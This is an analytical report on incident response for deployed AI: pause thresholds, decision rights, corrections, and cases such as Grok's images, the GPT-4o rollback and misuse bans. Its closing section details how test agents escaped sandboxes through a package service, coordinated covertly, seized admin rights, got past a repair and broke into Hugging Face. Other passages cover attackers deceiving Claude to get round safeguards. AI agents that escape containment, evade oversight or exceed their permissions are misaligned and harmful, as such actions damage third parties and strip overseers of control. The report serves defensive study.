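The simplest rule compares the cost of acting with the loss that acting would avert. Let p be the probability that serious harm will follow if nobody acts, L the loss that acting would avert in that case, and C the cost of acting. Staff who act pay C whether or not the danger is real. Staff who wait lose L with probability p, which averages p × L. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when

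p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L.

If a one-day pause costs $2 million and would avert a loss of $200 million, the threshold for pausing is a 1 per cent probability of that loss (2 ÷ 200). A team that pauses at a probability of 2 per cent will, on average, pause unnecessarily 49 times out of 50 but still save money, because the 50 pauses cost $100 million and the one that was needed averts a loss of $200 million.

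The threshold rises when a pause would prevent only part of the loss. If it would save half of the $200 million, staff should pause when the probability of harm is above 2 per cent. If it would save a tenth, the threshold is 10 per cent, and if it would save less than a hundredth, the pause isn't worth its cost even when the harm is certain. A pause may save that little when a user has already copied the dangerous material. Staff should count only the loss they can still prevent, including any repeat with other users.

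Cheap steps have much lower thresholds. The figures below are invented, for a danger that would cost $200 million if nobody acted.

| Step | Cost | Loss averted if the danger is real | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the suspect session | $1,000 | $20 million | 0.005% |
| Cut off internet access for all agents for a day | $500,000 | $120 million | 0.4% |
| Pause the whole service for a day | $2 million | $200 million | 1% |

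The last column compares each step with doing nothing. When a milder step is available, staff should compare the stronger step's extra cost with the extra harm it would avert. Pausing the whole service costs $1.5 million more than cutting off internet access and averts a further $80 million in harm, so the extra cost is justified only if the probability of harm is above 1.9 per cent.

The probability in the rule is the chance of serious harm, which is lower than the chance that an alert is correct. In the earlier example, nearly one alert in 100 was real. If one in ten real alerts would lead to the large loss, each alert has about a 0.1 per cent chance of leading to it. That chance is high enough to justify freezing the session but not cutting off every agent's internet access.

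OpenAI already applies this logic to customers' agents. According to *Misalignment monitoring*, its guide for software developers, the company's monitor can stop a conversation when it identifies a potential problem. The guide adds that a flag means only that somebody should review the agent's actions, and that the monitor sometimes flags legitimate activity. Such weak evidence would be a poor reason to shut down a service, but stopping a conversation usually delays one user briefly. O'Brien and colleagues likewise recommend a low threshold for gentle measures such as filtering answers and a high one for shutdown.

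A step that staff can easily reverse also gives them time to investigate. Waiting without acting makes sense only if little harm can happen in the meantime. O'Brien and colleagues favour automatic action for irreversible harms. A filter should block instructions for a new pathogen without waiting for staff to approve it, because the damage may be done once the user has the text.

Nobody will know these probabilities precisely, but a rough estimate is often enough. If the threshold is 1 per cent, staff should act whether the chance is 5 or 50 per cent. The losses are a bigger problem. People disagree about how to put a price on deaths, and an average is a poor guide to a loss so large that no one could recover from it. For such losses, a company has good reason to act below the calculated threshold. C should also include the damage that a false alarm does to people's trust in the next one,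 which raises the threshold.

### Observable events or judgement

An analyst shouldn't have to estimate L during an incident. The developer can do the calculation in advance and turn the result into triggers, which may be observable events or depend on somebody's judgement.

O'Brien and colleagues give an example of an observable trigger for biological weapons: the company calls an emergency meeting if there is evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless organism that takes the same skills to design. Including the harmless organism lets the response start before anyone designs a weapon. Triggers like these are quick to check and hard to dispute, and staff can test them in advance.

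Numerical triggers can fail because they measure a sign of danger rather than the danger itself. In the night-time scenario from the previous section, the automatic limit cuts off most users when users mark 3 per cent of answers as unsatisfactory. But people see only about a tenth of the faulty answers, and the rest go straight into other software. If the limit counts all answers, it takes effect only when about 30 per cent of them are wrong. The limit would also be useless against some kinds of misuse, since a user who has obtained a pathogen design has no reason to complain. Patient attackers can defeat other numerical triggers by spreading their activity over weeks.

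A trigger such as "serious danger" covers events that nobody listed. It also lets staff take account of context, such as a security test that the company has approved. However, two reasonable people may apply it differently, and discussing it takes time. The person judging may also have to justify a pause to others. On 27 June 2026, after an alert about agents scanning OpenAI's internal network, the staff on call advised that the test run did not need to stop. About two weeks later, agents in the same type of test broke into another company.

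Judgement works better when there is time to gather evidence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sets out how the company decides before release whether a model has crossed a threshold for dangerous abilities. Fixed test scores indicate that a model may have crossed it, and the company then decides by a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. It has sometimes treated a model as over the threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed it.

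A plan can use both listed events and judgement as triggers if each has a different role. A listed event should start the response automatically, and staff should need evidence to call the response off. When no listed event has occurred, it should still be possible to start a response on judgement alone, as O'Brien and colleagues recommend. Legislators face a similar choice when they write triggers into bills.

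### Who may act, and what if nobody answers?

Decision rights determine which of the two errors is more likely. Suppose that three people each miss one real incident in five and wrongly call for a pause in one false alarm out of 100. If any of them may order the pause alone, all three have to miss an incident for it to continue, which happens in

0.2³ = 0.008

of cases, or fewer than one in 100. Together they pause wrongly in about 3 per cent of false alarms. If all three must agree, wrong pauses almost disappear, but the group fails to act on

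1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49

of real incidents, or nearly half. In practice the gap between the two arrangements is smaller, because colleagues rarely judge independently.

The case for letting one person act is strongest when a pause would do much less damage than the harm it might prevent. O'Brien and colleagues point to Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker can pull to stop the production line. Amazon has adopted the idea in customer service, where agents can withdraw a product after reports of defects.

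The decision to restart can involve more people than the decision to stop. During the COVID-19 vaccine trials, if a participant fell ill, the investigator told the company running the trial, which told the regulator and an independent safety board. Either the company or the board could pause the trial. Before it could restart, the board had to investigate and make a recommendation, which regulators then reviewed. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this can be cumbersome, since AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one trial. An AI company with customers waiting would probably want fewer people involved in the decision to restart.

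For the coding agent in the previous section, a fuller set of decision rights might look like this.

| Action | Who may order it alone | Who must be consulted | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze a session | Monitoring software or the analyst on duty | Nobody | The session stays frozen |
| Cut off internet access for all agents | Incident lead or deputy | Nobody beforehand; lawyers and customer support hear afterwards | The analyst may order it after ten minutes |
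| Pause the whole service | Incident lead or deputy | Head of security, for up to ten minutes | The lead or deputy decides; if neither can be reached, the analyst does |
| Restore the service | Nobody | The engineers who tested the repair and the head of security | The restriction stays |

The last column matters most at night and on holidays. If nobody responds, most restrictions on a hosted model should take effect, because an unnecessary pause is less harmful than failing to pause when needed. However, customers whose safety depends on the service should move to the agreed fallback before the restriction begins.

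Ordinary corporate governance is too slow for deciding when to set off a contingency plan. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for new models, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. That process suits a product launch, but an engineer can't use it to decide whether to stop an agent in the middle of the night.

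### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

OpenAI published more specific rules in August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. The company did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

The rules apply to software that reads a model's written reasoning and its actions during research. When the software finds something worrying, OpenAI aims to notify its security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, who may end the experiment. If they cannot prove within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if paged staff do not respond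 quickly.

The most important feature is the burden of proof: a severe alert now leads to a pause unless somebody can show that it is false. Previously, somebody had to decide that an experiment was dangerous enough to stop. Under the threshold rule, this amounts to acting at a very low probability of harm, which is reasonable because pausing one experiment costs far less than pausing a public service. If a pause costs $20,000 and could avert a loss of $200 million, it is worthwhile when the chance of that loss is above one in 10,000.

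The time limits are less impressive. If the notice and the staff's response each take the full 30 minutes, the agents could run for an hour after the software finds the problem, which is four times OWASP's sample limit for starting containment. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, so an hour would have been soon enough in that case. A faster incident would need the automatic shutdown, which was unfinished when OpenAI described it. Until it is ready, a team could freeze the experiment as soon as the page goes out and spend the 30 minutes deciding whether to resume it.

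OpenAI is also adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions by a model that conflict with what its developer or user intended, to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The protocol has four parts:

- Triggers graded by severity, with a set response for each level. They cover attempts to get around security boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents, and evasion of other companies' security controls.
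- A procedure for sorting and escalating reports, whether they come from monitoring software or from an employee.
- A more specific list of the teams that must take part in a response, including security and safety staff.
- Decision rights for pausing or ending an activity, isolating systems, imposing other containment measures, notifying affected parties and approving a return to service.

OpenAI's outline of its work in progress covers most of what a plan should say about authority, and its triggers are mainly observable events. But it lists the decisions that need an owner and does not name the owners, so outsiders cannot tell whether one engineer could stop a valuable training run over a manager's objection.

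In September the company gave all employees the right to flag suspected cases of misalignment for review, and those who are overruled on whether to disclose a case can take it to senior leaders (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). This helps information reach the people in charge, but it is weaker than an Andon cord because employees can only report a problem, not stop it.

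### Why companies hesitate

The threshold rule compares costs and losses regardless of who bears them. A developer pays most of the cost of a pause, while much of the harm may fall on other people. Suppose that only $10 million of the $200 million loss would fall on the developer, through compensation and lost business. Its own threshold for the $2 million pause is then 2 ÷ 10, or 20 per cent, instead of 1 per cent. If the probability of harm is between 1 and 20 per cent, the pause is worthwhile for society but not for the company.

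O'Brien and colleagues describe several pressures that raise the developer's threshold for pausing a model even further. A pause cuts revenue, and some customers may move to a competitor and stay there. The pause can also damage the developer's reputation by breaking other firms' products that rely on the model. Customers may sue if their contracts do not allow the developer to withdraw the model. A cautious developer also can't be sure that its competitors would do the same, and open-weight models may soon offer the ability it has restricted.

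Companies do sometimes accept delays for the sake of safety. In July 2026 OpenAI took down a popular internal system for more testing, and an employee quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* acknowledged that this slowed the company's own work. The following month, Mowshowitz reported, chief executive Sam Altman said that OpenAI had paused training of its next model, Astra, for two weeks and was holding back a larger training run. Altman called safety more important than "any company's momentum". eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* put the additional computing needed during development at 20 per cent. These measures slowed research, so they are weaker evidence of what a company would do if it had to switch off a product with millions of paying customers.

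The remedies that O'Brien and colleagues propose work mostly by making a pause cheaper for the company that orders it. Contracts can tell customers in advance which restrictions the developer may impose and set the refund or credit for lost service. These clauses and agreements on fallbacks reduce legal risk more reliably than they reduce harm, because a customer may sign the contract and never build the fallback.

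Another proposal is modelled on shipping, where shipowners pool large losses through mutual insurers called protection and indemnity clubs. AI developers could form a similar club that pays part of a member's losses when the member has to withdraw a model. If the club paid half of the $2 million, the developer's threshold in the example would fall from 20 to 10 per cent. The club would need rules on membership and payouts to keep out free riders, and it could not pay so much that members became careless about releasing dangerous models.

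Greater liability would increase the developer's own losses if the harm occurred. If the law made the developer pay for $100 million of the harm instead of $10 million, its threshold for the full $2 million pause would fall to 2 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues suggest penalties for companies that fail to withdraw a dangerous model promptly, and shared industry procedures so that a cautious company is less likely to act alone.

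Everyone can see the disruption caused by an unnecessary pause and who ordered it, whereas several people usually share the blame for a missed incident. An analyst on duty who expects a reprimand for a false alarm will wait for more evidence, whatever threshold the company has calculated. The plan should therefore state that nobody will be punished for ordering a pause in good faith, and managers should expect most of those pauses to prove unnecessary.

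## Which actions limit the damage, and how?

Once an incident has begun, the damage depends on how fast the harm builds up and how long people take to stop it. A simple model is

damage = initial loss + rate of harm × (hours to detect + hours to decide + hours to act).

The initial loss is whatever nobody could have saved by reacting, such as a pathogen design that a user copied at once. The rest builds up until the response takes effect. Suppose that an intruder uses a hijacked AI agent to break into 10 customer accounts an hour, and that there is no initial loss. The developer needs 20 hours to notice, three to decide what to do and one to cut the agent off. The damage is

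10 × (20 + 3 + 1) = 240 accounts.

If better monitoring cuts detection time to one hour, the damage falls to 10 × (1 + 3 + 1) = 50 accounts. Making the decision instantly but keeping the slow monitoring saves only 30 of the 240.

Delay matters far more when harm spreads. Suppose that the intruder starts with 10 accounts and uses each one to reach others, so that the number doubles every two hours. In 24 hours it doubles twelve times, which gives

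10 × 2¹² = 40,960 accounts.

In five hours it reaches only about 57. Skipping the three hours of discussion would also prevent a larger share of the damage here, almost two-thirds compared with an eighth in the first case.

A single break-in can quickly lead to many more, although the number can't keep doubling for long because the targets run out. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), criminals who had broken into one software provider used that access to take data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers.

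### Five kinds of deployment correction

A deployment correction is a restriction that a developer places on a model already in use. O'Brien and colleagues sort them into five kinds, which affect the damage differently.

| Correction | Examples | Effect on the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block an account; admit only approved customers | Ends the harm done by the people it excludes |
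| Limits on the rate of use | Cap the requests per hour or the number of users | Lowers the rate of harm |
| Limits on features | Filter answers; stop customers from retraining the model | Ends or reduces one type of harm |
| Limits on kinds of use | Forbid high-stakes uses; cut off web browsing and other tools | Ends the harm that depends on that use |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model; cut the power; destroy the model | Ends all new harm from that model |

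None of these actions recovers the initial loss. Developers often have to combine them. Tech Policy Press (2024) gives the example of a hostile group that uses a model to attack essential services. The developer blocks the group's members if it can identify them. Otherwise, it may have to admit only already vetted customers, cap their requests and restrict the riskiest cyber functions.

### Blocking users

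Blocking an account is usually the least disruptive correction because it doesn't affect other users, but staff first have to identify the account. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimated that the agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

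Anthropic's staff spent ten days mapping the operation. They banned the accounts used in the attacks as they identified them, notified victims where appropriate and worked with the authorities. The bans came too late for a handful of organisations that the group had already broken into. Evidence also suggested that the group had handed its access to other teams, who could carry on without Claude.

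Ten days is a long time for an attack of this type. In Anthropic's published examples, the agent took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and two to six hours to extract and sort a database. Its human operators needed only minutes to approve each stage. At that pace, the agent could do both jobs at least twice if an account stayed open for one extra day.

That is an argument for banning each account on sight, as Anthropic did, but there is also a case for waiting. O'Brien and colleagues note that security teams sometimes leave attackers undisturbed to learn who they are and how to keep them out. If staff ban one account early, the group may move to others that nobody has found. The attack continues while staff wait, so a plan that allows waiting should set a time limit.

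Attackers can get around bans by keeping spare accounts. In 2026 Anthropic found that the Chinese company Alibaba was using Claude for distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Other attackers use an honest customer's identity. Anthropic describes criminals who stole an API key, a password that lets software use the model, and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks.

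Bans also affect people who broke no rules. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, which is about one in ten appeals but fewer than one in 200 bans. The true error rate is probably between the two, because some wrongly banned people never appeal and people who broke the rules have less reason to appeal.

### Slowing everyone down

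Rate limits are useful when staff know that something is wrong but not who is responsible. At their peak, the espionage group's agents made thousands of requests, often several per second. A cap set at the speed of a fast typist would have slowed them greatly, but it would also have slowed the many honest customers whose agents now work at machine speed.

Slowing an attack can be worth more than it seems. Take the intruder whose accounts double every two hours. Staff impose a cap when the intruder has 10 accounts, and it halves the speed of the attack, so that the number doubles every four hours. They then need 24 hours to find the cause and stop it. By that time the intruder has

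10 × 2⁶ = 640 accounts

instead of 40,960. Halving the speed has cut the damage by a factor of 64. If the harm had been growing at a steady rate, the same cap would only have halved it.

The usual way to evade a cap is to spread the work over more accounts. At its peak, Alibaba's operation made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. With a limit of 100 a day per account, it would have needed about 30,000 accounts to keep up that volume. A large organisation could still manage this, though with more difficulty, so a cap works best alongside checks that make new accounts hard to create.

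A usage cap does almost nothing against harms that need only one answer, because someone who wants a recipe for a nerve agent, for example, can wait an hour for it.

### Removing a feature: Grok's image editing

Limiting a feature can leave most of a product working. The developer can filter certain answers, reduce how much earlier text the model takes into account, or stop it from setting its own sub-goals. Covering every way to reach the feature is difficult, as the case of Grok shows.

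Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X, where users can ask it to alter photographs. On 31 December 2025, Musk posted an image that Grok had made of him in a bikini, and users began asking it to undress photographs of women and children. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from the account in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. It conservatively estimated that 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the number of sexualised images at more than 3 million, but it also counted images of men and children and covered two more days.

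Even on the lower estimate, Grok was posting about 8,300 sexualised images an hour, so each day of delay added about 200,000. On 6 January, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history and did not mention the images. X first limited image creation on 8 January, eight days after the surge began, by restricting it to paying subscribers.

The subscriber rule was a blunt limit on users. It significantly reduced the number of images, but it also stopped free users from making harmless pictures and let paying users continue as before. According to DW, xAI aimed to prevent anonymous abuse. About a week later, X introduced a narrower limit for everyone. Its safety team said it had stopped the account from editing images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis". X also blocked users from generating such images in places where they are illegal, though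 people can often evade this block by disguising their location.

After that, the account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Conger and colleagues also found that the restrictions did not extend to Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters tested the chatbot with photographs of themselves. Grok met 45 of their 55 requests between 14 and 16 January, according to the news site dev.ua. In 17 of those 45 cases, the reporters had said that the images would be used to humiliate someone. The test shows that X had restricted one outlet for the images while the underlying model would still make them. It was small and its prompts were chosen to probe the limits, so it can't show how often ordinary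 users succeeded.

The limits also came too late for the images already in circulation, which X needed to delete separately. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in the campaign group's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. Even after a post had disappeared, anyone with the image's direct address could still open the image.

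The UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), welcomed X's measures but kept its investigation open. In November 2026 Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Virginia's attorney general alleged that the companies had deliberately removed standard safeguards to attract users. SpaceXSI, a defendant, said it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. Eight days is slow for switching off image editing while staff work out a better rule, though it might be prompt for a product change that needs careful testing.

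Users who meet a restriction may also switch to another model. Anthropic reported that Zhipu, another Chinese developer, tried to copy the cyber skills of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up because of the safeguards. Zhipu's staff then switched to Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 and to a rival company's model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. A developer that restricts its newest model should therefore check whether its older models offer the same ability.

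### Restricting what people use a model for

A developer can forbid a use, such as running a power grid, or offer a narrower version of the model that suits only one type of work. Most customers are unaffected, but those who built a product around the forbidden use may suddenly lose that product. These restrictions also require the developer to know what its customers are doing.

Attackers can hide what they are using a model for. The espionage group falsely told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. They also divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. In another case, fraudsters used Claude to run thousands of fake personas on dating apps, which sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Their instructions to the model resembled those for an ordinary role-playing product, and no single conversation revealed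 the fraud, so a rule against romance scams would not have helped staff who checked conversations individually. Anthropic ended the operation by banning the accounts and organisations behind it.

Limits on tools are easier to enforce because they don't depend on anyone's honesty. If a developer stops a model from sending commands to other software, a user can't get around the limit by lying about their purpose. The espionage group relied on this ability, using a framework that connected Claude to network scanners, password crackers and other standard security programs. The developer couldn't delete those programs from the group's machines, but it could in principle have stopped Claude from operating them. That would also have blocked every legitimate security tester who works the same way, so a tool limit is more suitable as a stopgap for a few days than as a permanent rule, unless the developer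 can restore access to customers whose identity it has checked.

### Shutting down or going back a version

A developer can shut down a model without knowing who is causing the harm or how. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its offensive posts, and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days because it made things up. Both shutdowns stopped new answers but couldn't undo the effects of those people had already read. O'Brien and colleagues point out that these were easy cases, because few other products had come to depend on either model so soon. Withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses rely on can also cause serious harm.

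Staff can also shut down a model to different degrees. They can remove it from sale, disconnect the machines that run it or destroy the model. The more drastic steps make it harder for someone to restart the model under pressure, but they also make mistakes harder to reverse. An attacker can evade even a complete shutdown by switching to another company's model.

When an update causes the fault, it is often better to roll back, which means replacing the faulty version with an earlier one so that users keep a working product. OpenAI did this in April 2025 after an update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, too eager to please. The date comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

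| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release and began watching how people used it |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable; changed the model's standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began the rollback, which took about 24 hours |

Detecting the problem took most of the time. The first correction came about three days after the release began, and the rollback ended about five days after it began. OpenAI acted the same day it recognised the problem. ChatGPT had 500 million active users, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. OpenAI restored the old version for free users first and then for paying users, spreading the work over a day to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

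The change of instructions on Sunday night was a sensible stopgap. Suppose that a fault harms 10 people an hour and a full repair takes 24 hours. A partial fix that takes one hour and prevents 80 per cent of the harm reduces the total from 240 people to

10 × 1 + 2 × 23 = 56.

A team does better to apply a mediocre fix first than to spend the whole day on a perfect repair. OpenAI said its stopgap was meant to mitigate much of the problem, but it has not published how much the stopgap removed.

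The rollback stopped the new version from flattering people in later conversations, but it came too late for anyone who had already acted on its answers. OpenAI acknowledged that the update had validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, but nobody knows how many people were harmed. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had warned before the release that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and the company went ahead because its other tests looked good.

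When a developer rolls back an update, users lose whatever it had improved. In this case, OpenAI had been trying to make better use of memory and more recent data. A rollback also requires a safe earlier version. If the update had fixed a security weakness, rolling it back would reopen that weakness, and attackers who had read about the fix would know where to look.

### Passwords, machines and weights

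Some harm continues after the developer has restricted the model, because the intruder or the agent has already obtained other means of access. Staff then have to withdraw passwords and permissions quickly. In one case that Anthropic investigated, criminals started with a single token stolen from a developer (a digital pass that stands in for a password) and had full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so cancelling the token will not get them out if detection takes 20 hours.

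Changing the stolen passwords may not remove the intruder either. During one of the espionage group's database thefts, Claude created an extra user account as a hidden way back in. A Russian espionage group that Anthropic disrupted in 2026 registered its own devices with its victims' systems for the same purpose. Staff need to cancel what the intruder took and also look for anything the intruder added. Cancelling access interrupts honest users' sessions, and automated software that relies on a cancelled password stops working until someone replaces it.

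Isolating a machine means cutting its network connections while leaving it switched on, which stops the harm from spreading and preserves the evidence in its memory. Unlike blocking known malicious programs, isolation also works against new versions of them. The Russian group used AI agents to check whether security products could detect its software, then modify and rebuild it until it went undetected. Defenders who block one version may soon face another, but no version can send data from a disconnected machine. Isolation fails if the intruder has already moved elsewhere, and it takes every legitimate service on the machine offline.

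A model's weights need protection before anyone copies them, since none of the five corrections works on a stolen copy. O'Brien and colleagues count theft of the weights among the irreversible acts that justify an automatic response. Locking the weights means withdrawing permission to read or export them, except for the few machines that must run the model. Limiting the rate of outgoing data also slows copying. At 10 megabytes a second, copying one terabyte of weights takes almost 28 hours. Researchers who need the weights lose access during the lock, so the plan should specify who can lift it.

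Securing a model's weights doesn't prevent distillation, which trains another model on the original's responses. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges in Alibaba's distillation operation between May and July 2026, and none of them required access to the weights. A model trained on such exchanges can acquire some of the original's abilities without its safeguards. To prevent that, the developer has to limit who can use the original model and how fast they can use it.

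### Warning the people affected

A warning lets other people stop harm that the developer can't. After the espionage group passed its access to other teams, Anthropic could ban every account involved, but only the victims could remove the intruders from their networks. In the damage model, a warning shortens the time until somebody acts in each place the harm has reached. If the owners of the 240 compromised accounts are warned within an hour, many can change their passwords before the intruder uses what was stolen.

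Other developers may need a warning too. The dating-app fraudsters used Claude for conversation and other companies' models to suggest replies and edit pictures. Anthropic shared its findings with those companies and told Apple and Google how the apps had evaded their app store checks. Without such warnings, the fraudsters could have replaced the one banned model and kept the rest of the business running.

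A warning can also do harm if it comes too early or says too much. An intruder who is reading a victim's email will see a warning sent there and may start deleting evidence or copying data faster, so the developer should phone instead. The developer should also explain what the victim needs to do, because telling someone that their account "may be affected" gives them little reason to act quickly.

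## How did OpenAI respond when its own agents broke into another company?

In July 2026 OpenAI had to use several of these measures on its own software. It was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can find and exploit weaknesses in computer programs. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was not supposed to reach the internet. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards because they would have hidden what the models could do. The agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July hundreds of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face. Most ran on an experimental model that OpenAI used only for its own research, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company sells.

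The agents got out through a service inside OpenAI's network that supplied them with software packages. They had no direct internet connection, but the service did, and agents in separate sandboxes shared it. According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble began during training on 12 May, when an agent that lacked a file left a note on the service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the service had become a message board. By 26 May agents had also found a way to make the service fetch pages from the internet for them.

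Staff noticed some of this at the time. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission. After the alert of 27 June, the staff on call let the test run continue. The alert also led them to the same message board. Agents had taken administrator rights over the package service on 26 June, but nobody at OpenAI discovered that until July.

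### A repair that lasted 47 hours

Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the package service, which stopped working. While restoring it the next day, staff found accounts and programs that no employee had put there, and at 19:50 on 5 July they opened a security incident (all times are UTC). They took the service offline, saved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By 01:16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after opening the incident, they had a rebuilt version running, with the known weakness blocked and the shared password removed. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

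At 00:06 on 8 July, just under 47 hours after the rebuild, agents reached an outside website again. That afternoon they set up a new message board.

The agents had found another previously unknown weakness in the same software. Staff couldn't have patched it in advance, but they had good reason to expect something like it, because the agents had just found one unknown flaw and the rebuilt version still linked the sandboxes to a machine with internet access. The rebuilt version did stop the old methods, and three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed on 6 July. It would therefore have passed a check that only repeated the known attacks.

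The agents also had the same reason to escape as before. The test that staff restarted on 7 July still included the 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident.

The model's training was also part of the problem. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates its start to 11 June, when the first message board was in use. OpenAI later found that agents had sometimes earned rewards in training for probing systems they were not meant to touch, and that they did so more often as training went on. Rebuilding the package service erased the board's messages but could not change what the model had learned.

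The leaders in charge of the response on 5 July did not know most of this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they were unaware of the significance of the message board, which other employees had seen in May and June. The leaders repaired the software that the agents had broken into, and the company then restarted the agents. In O'Brien and colleagues' terms, this was containment without full remediation, because the cause lay partly in the agents.

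A staged restart might have caught the new escape, which happened within about a day of the tests resuming. Staff could have run a few dozen agents on the unsolved tasks while watching the package service for outside connections. This would have delayed the tests by a day or two, and it might still have missed the escape, because a few dozen agents have fewer chances to find a new weakness than tens of thousands do.

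### From the break-in to the shutdown

On 10 July an agent found 14 working access tokens for Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. At 16:07 on 11 July, a Saturday, agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 servers in all and copied four private code repositories and some private data.

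Hugging Face cut off the access of OpenAI's agents on 13 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken in and said it did not know which model the system used. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had taken any of OpenAI's data.

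At 12:03 on 19 July OpenAI's security software raised an alert about unusual activity by accounts connected with the package service. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the test at 17:37, but they had no reason yet to connect it with Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service, and they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while dealing with an intruder, and had seen the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. OpenAI discovered what its agents had done because it warned Hugging Face, which it thought might be at risk.

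OpenAI then took these steps.

| Date | Action |
|---|---|
| 20 July | Terminated six workloads that the agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that they used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that they had made; blocked ExploitGym completely; cut off outside network access for research sandboxes; told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | Disclosed its role publicly |
| By 23 July | Reported that it had shut down all work using the experimental model's family and locked the weights |
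| 25 July | Stopped all training and use of the experimental model and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | Found and shut down another version from the same family |

This response was much more thorough than the repair on 6 July. Staff removed the package service from the research sandboxes altogether, removed the agents' accounts, rebuilt the affected machines and withdrew the model. OpenAI acknowledges that these steps significantly delayed its research.

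The last dates in the table point to a weakness in the plan's preparation. Six days after OpenAI reported that it had shut down the whole model family, it found a version with little traffic that it had missed. A developer can't quickly shut down a model if it doesn't know where every copy is running. An up-to-date list of every copy, the machines it runs on and the person responsible for it would have made the 23 July order easier to carry out.

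The list of victims also grew on 28 July, when OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had used an account on each of four other online services during the incident. It said they had relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another and only read from the other two.

### Where the time went

With the clock started at the first command on Hugging Face's servers, the three delays in the damage model come out as follows.

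| Stage | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | First command, 11 July, 16:07 | Alert, 19 July, 12:03 | 188 hours |
| Decision | Alert, 19 July, 12:03 | Staff begin stopping the test, 17:37 | 5.6 hours |
| Action on the test | 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI blocks all new runs, by the end of 20 July | At most 30 hours |
| Action on the model family | 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI shuts down the last known version, 29 July | About 10 days |

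OpenAI's response did almost nothing to limit the harm to Hugging Face because detection took so long. The agents had already lost access on 13 July, six days before the alert. Luck may also have limited the harm. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, including those of every central coordinator that Wijk and colleagues identified, and activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. The investigators could not find out why the runs ended.

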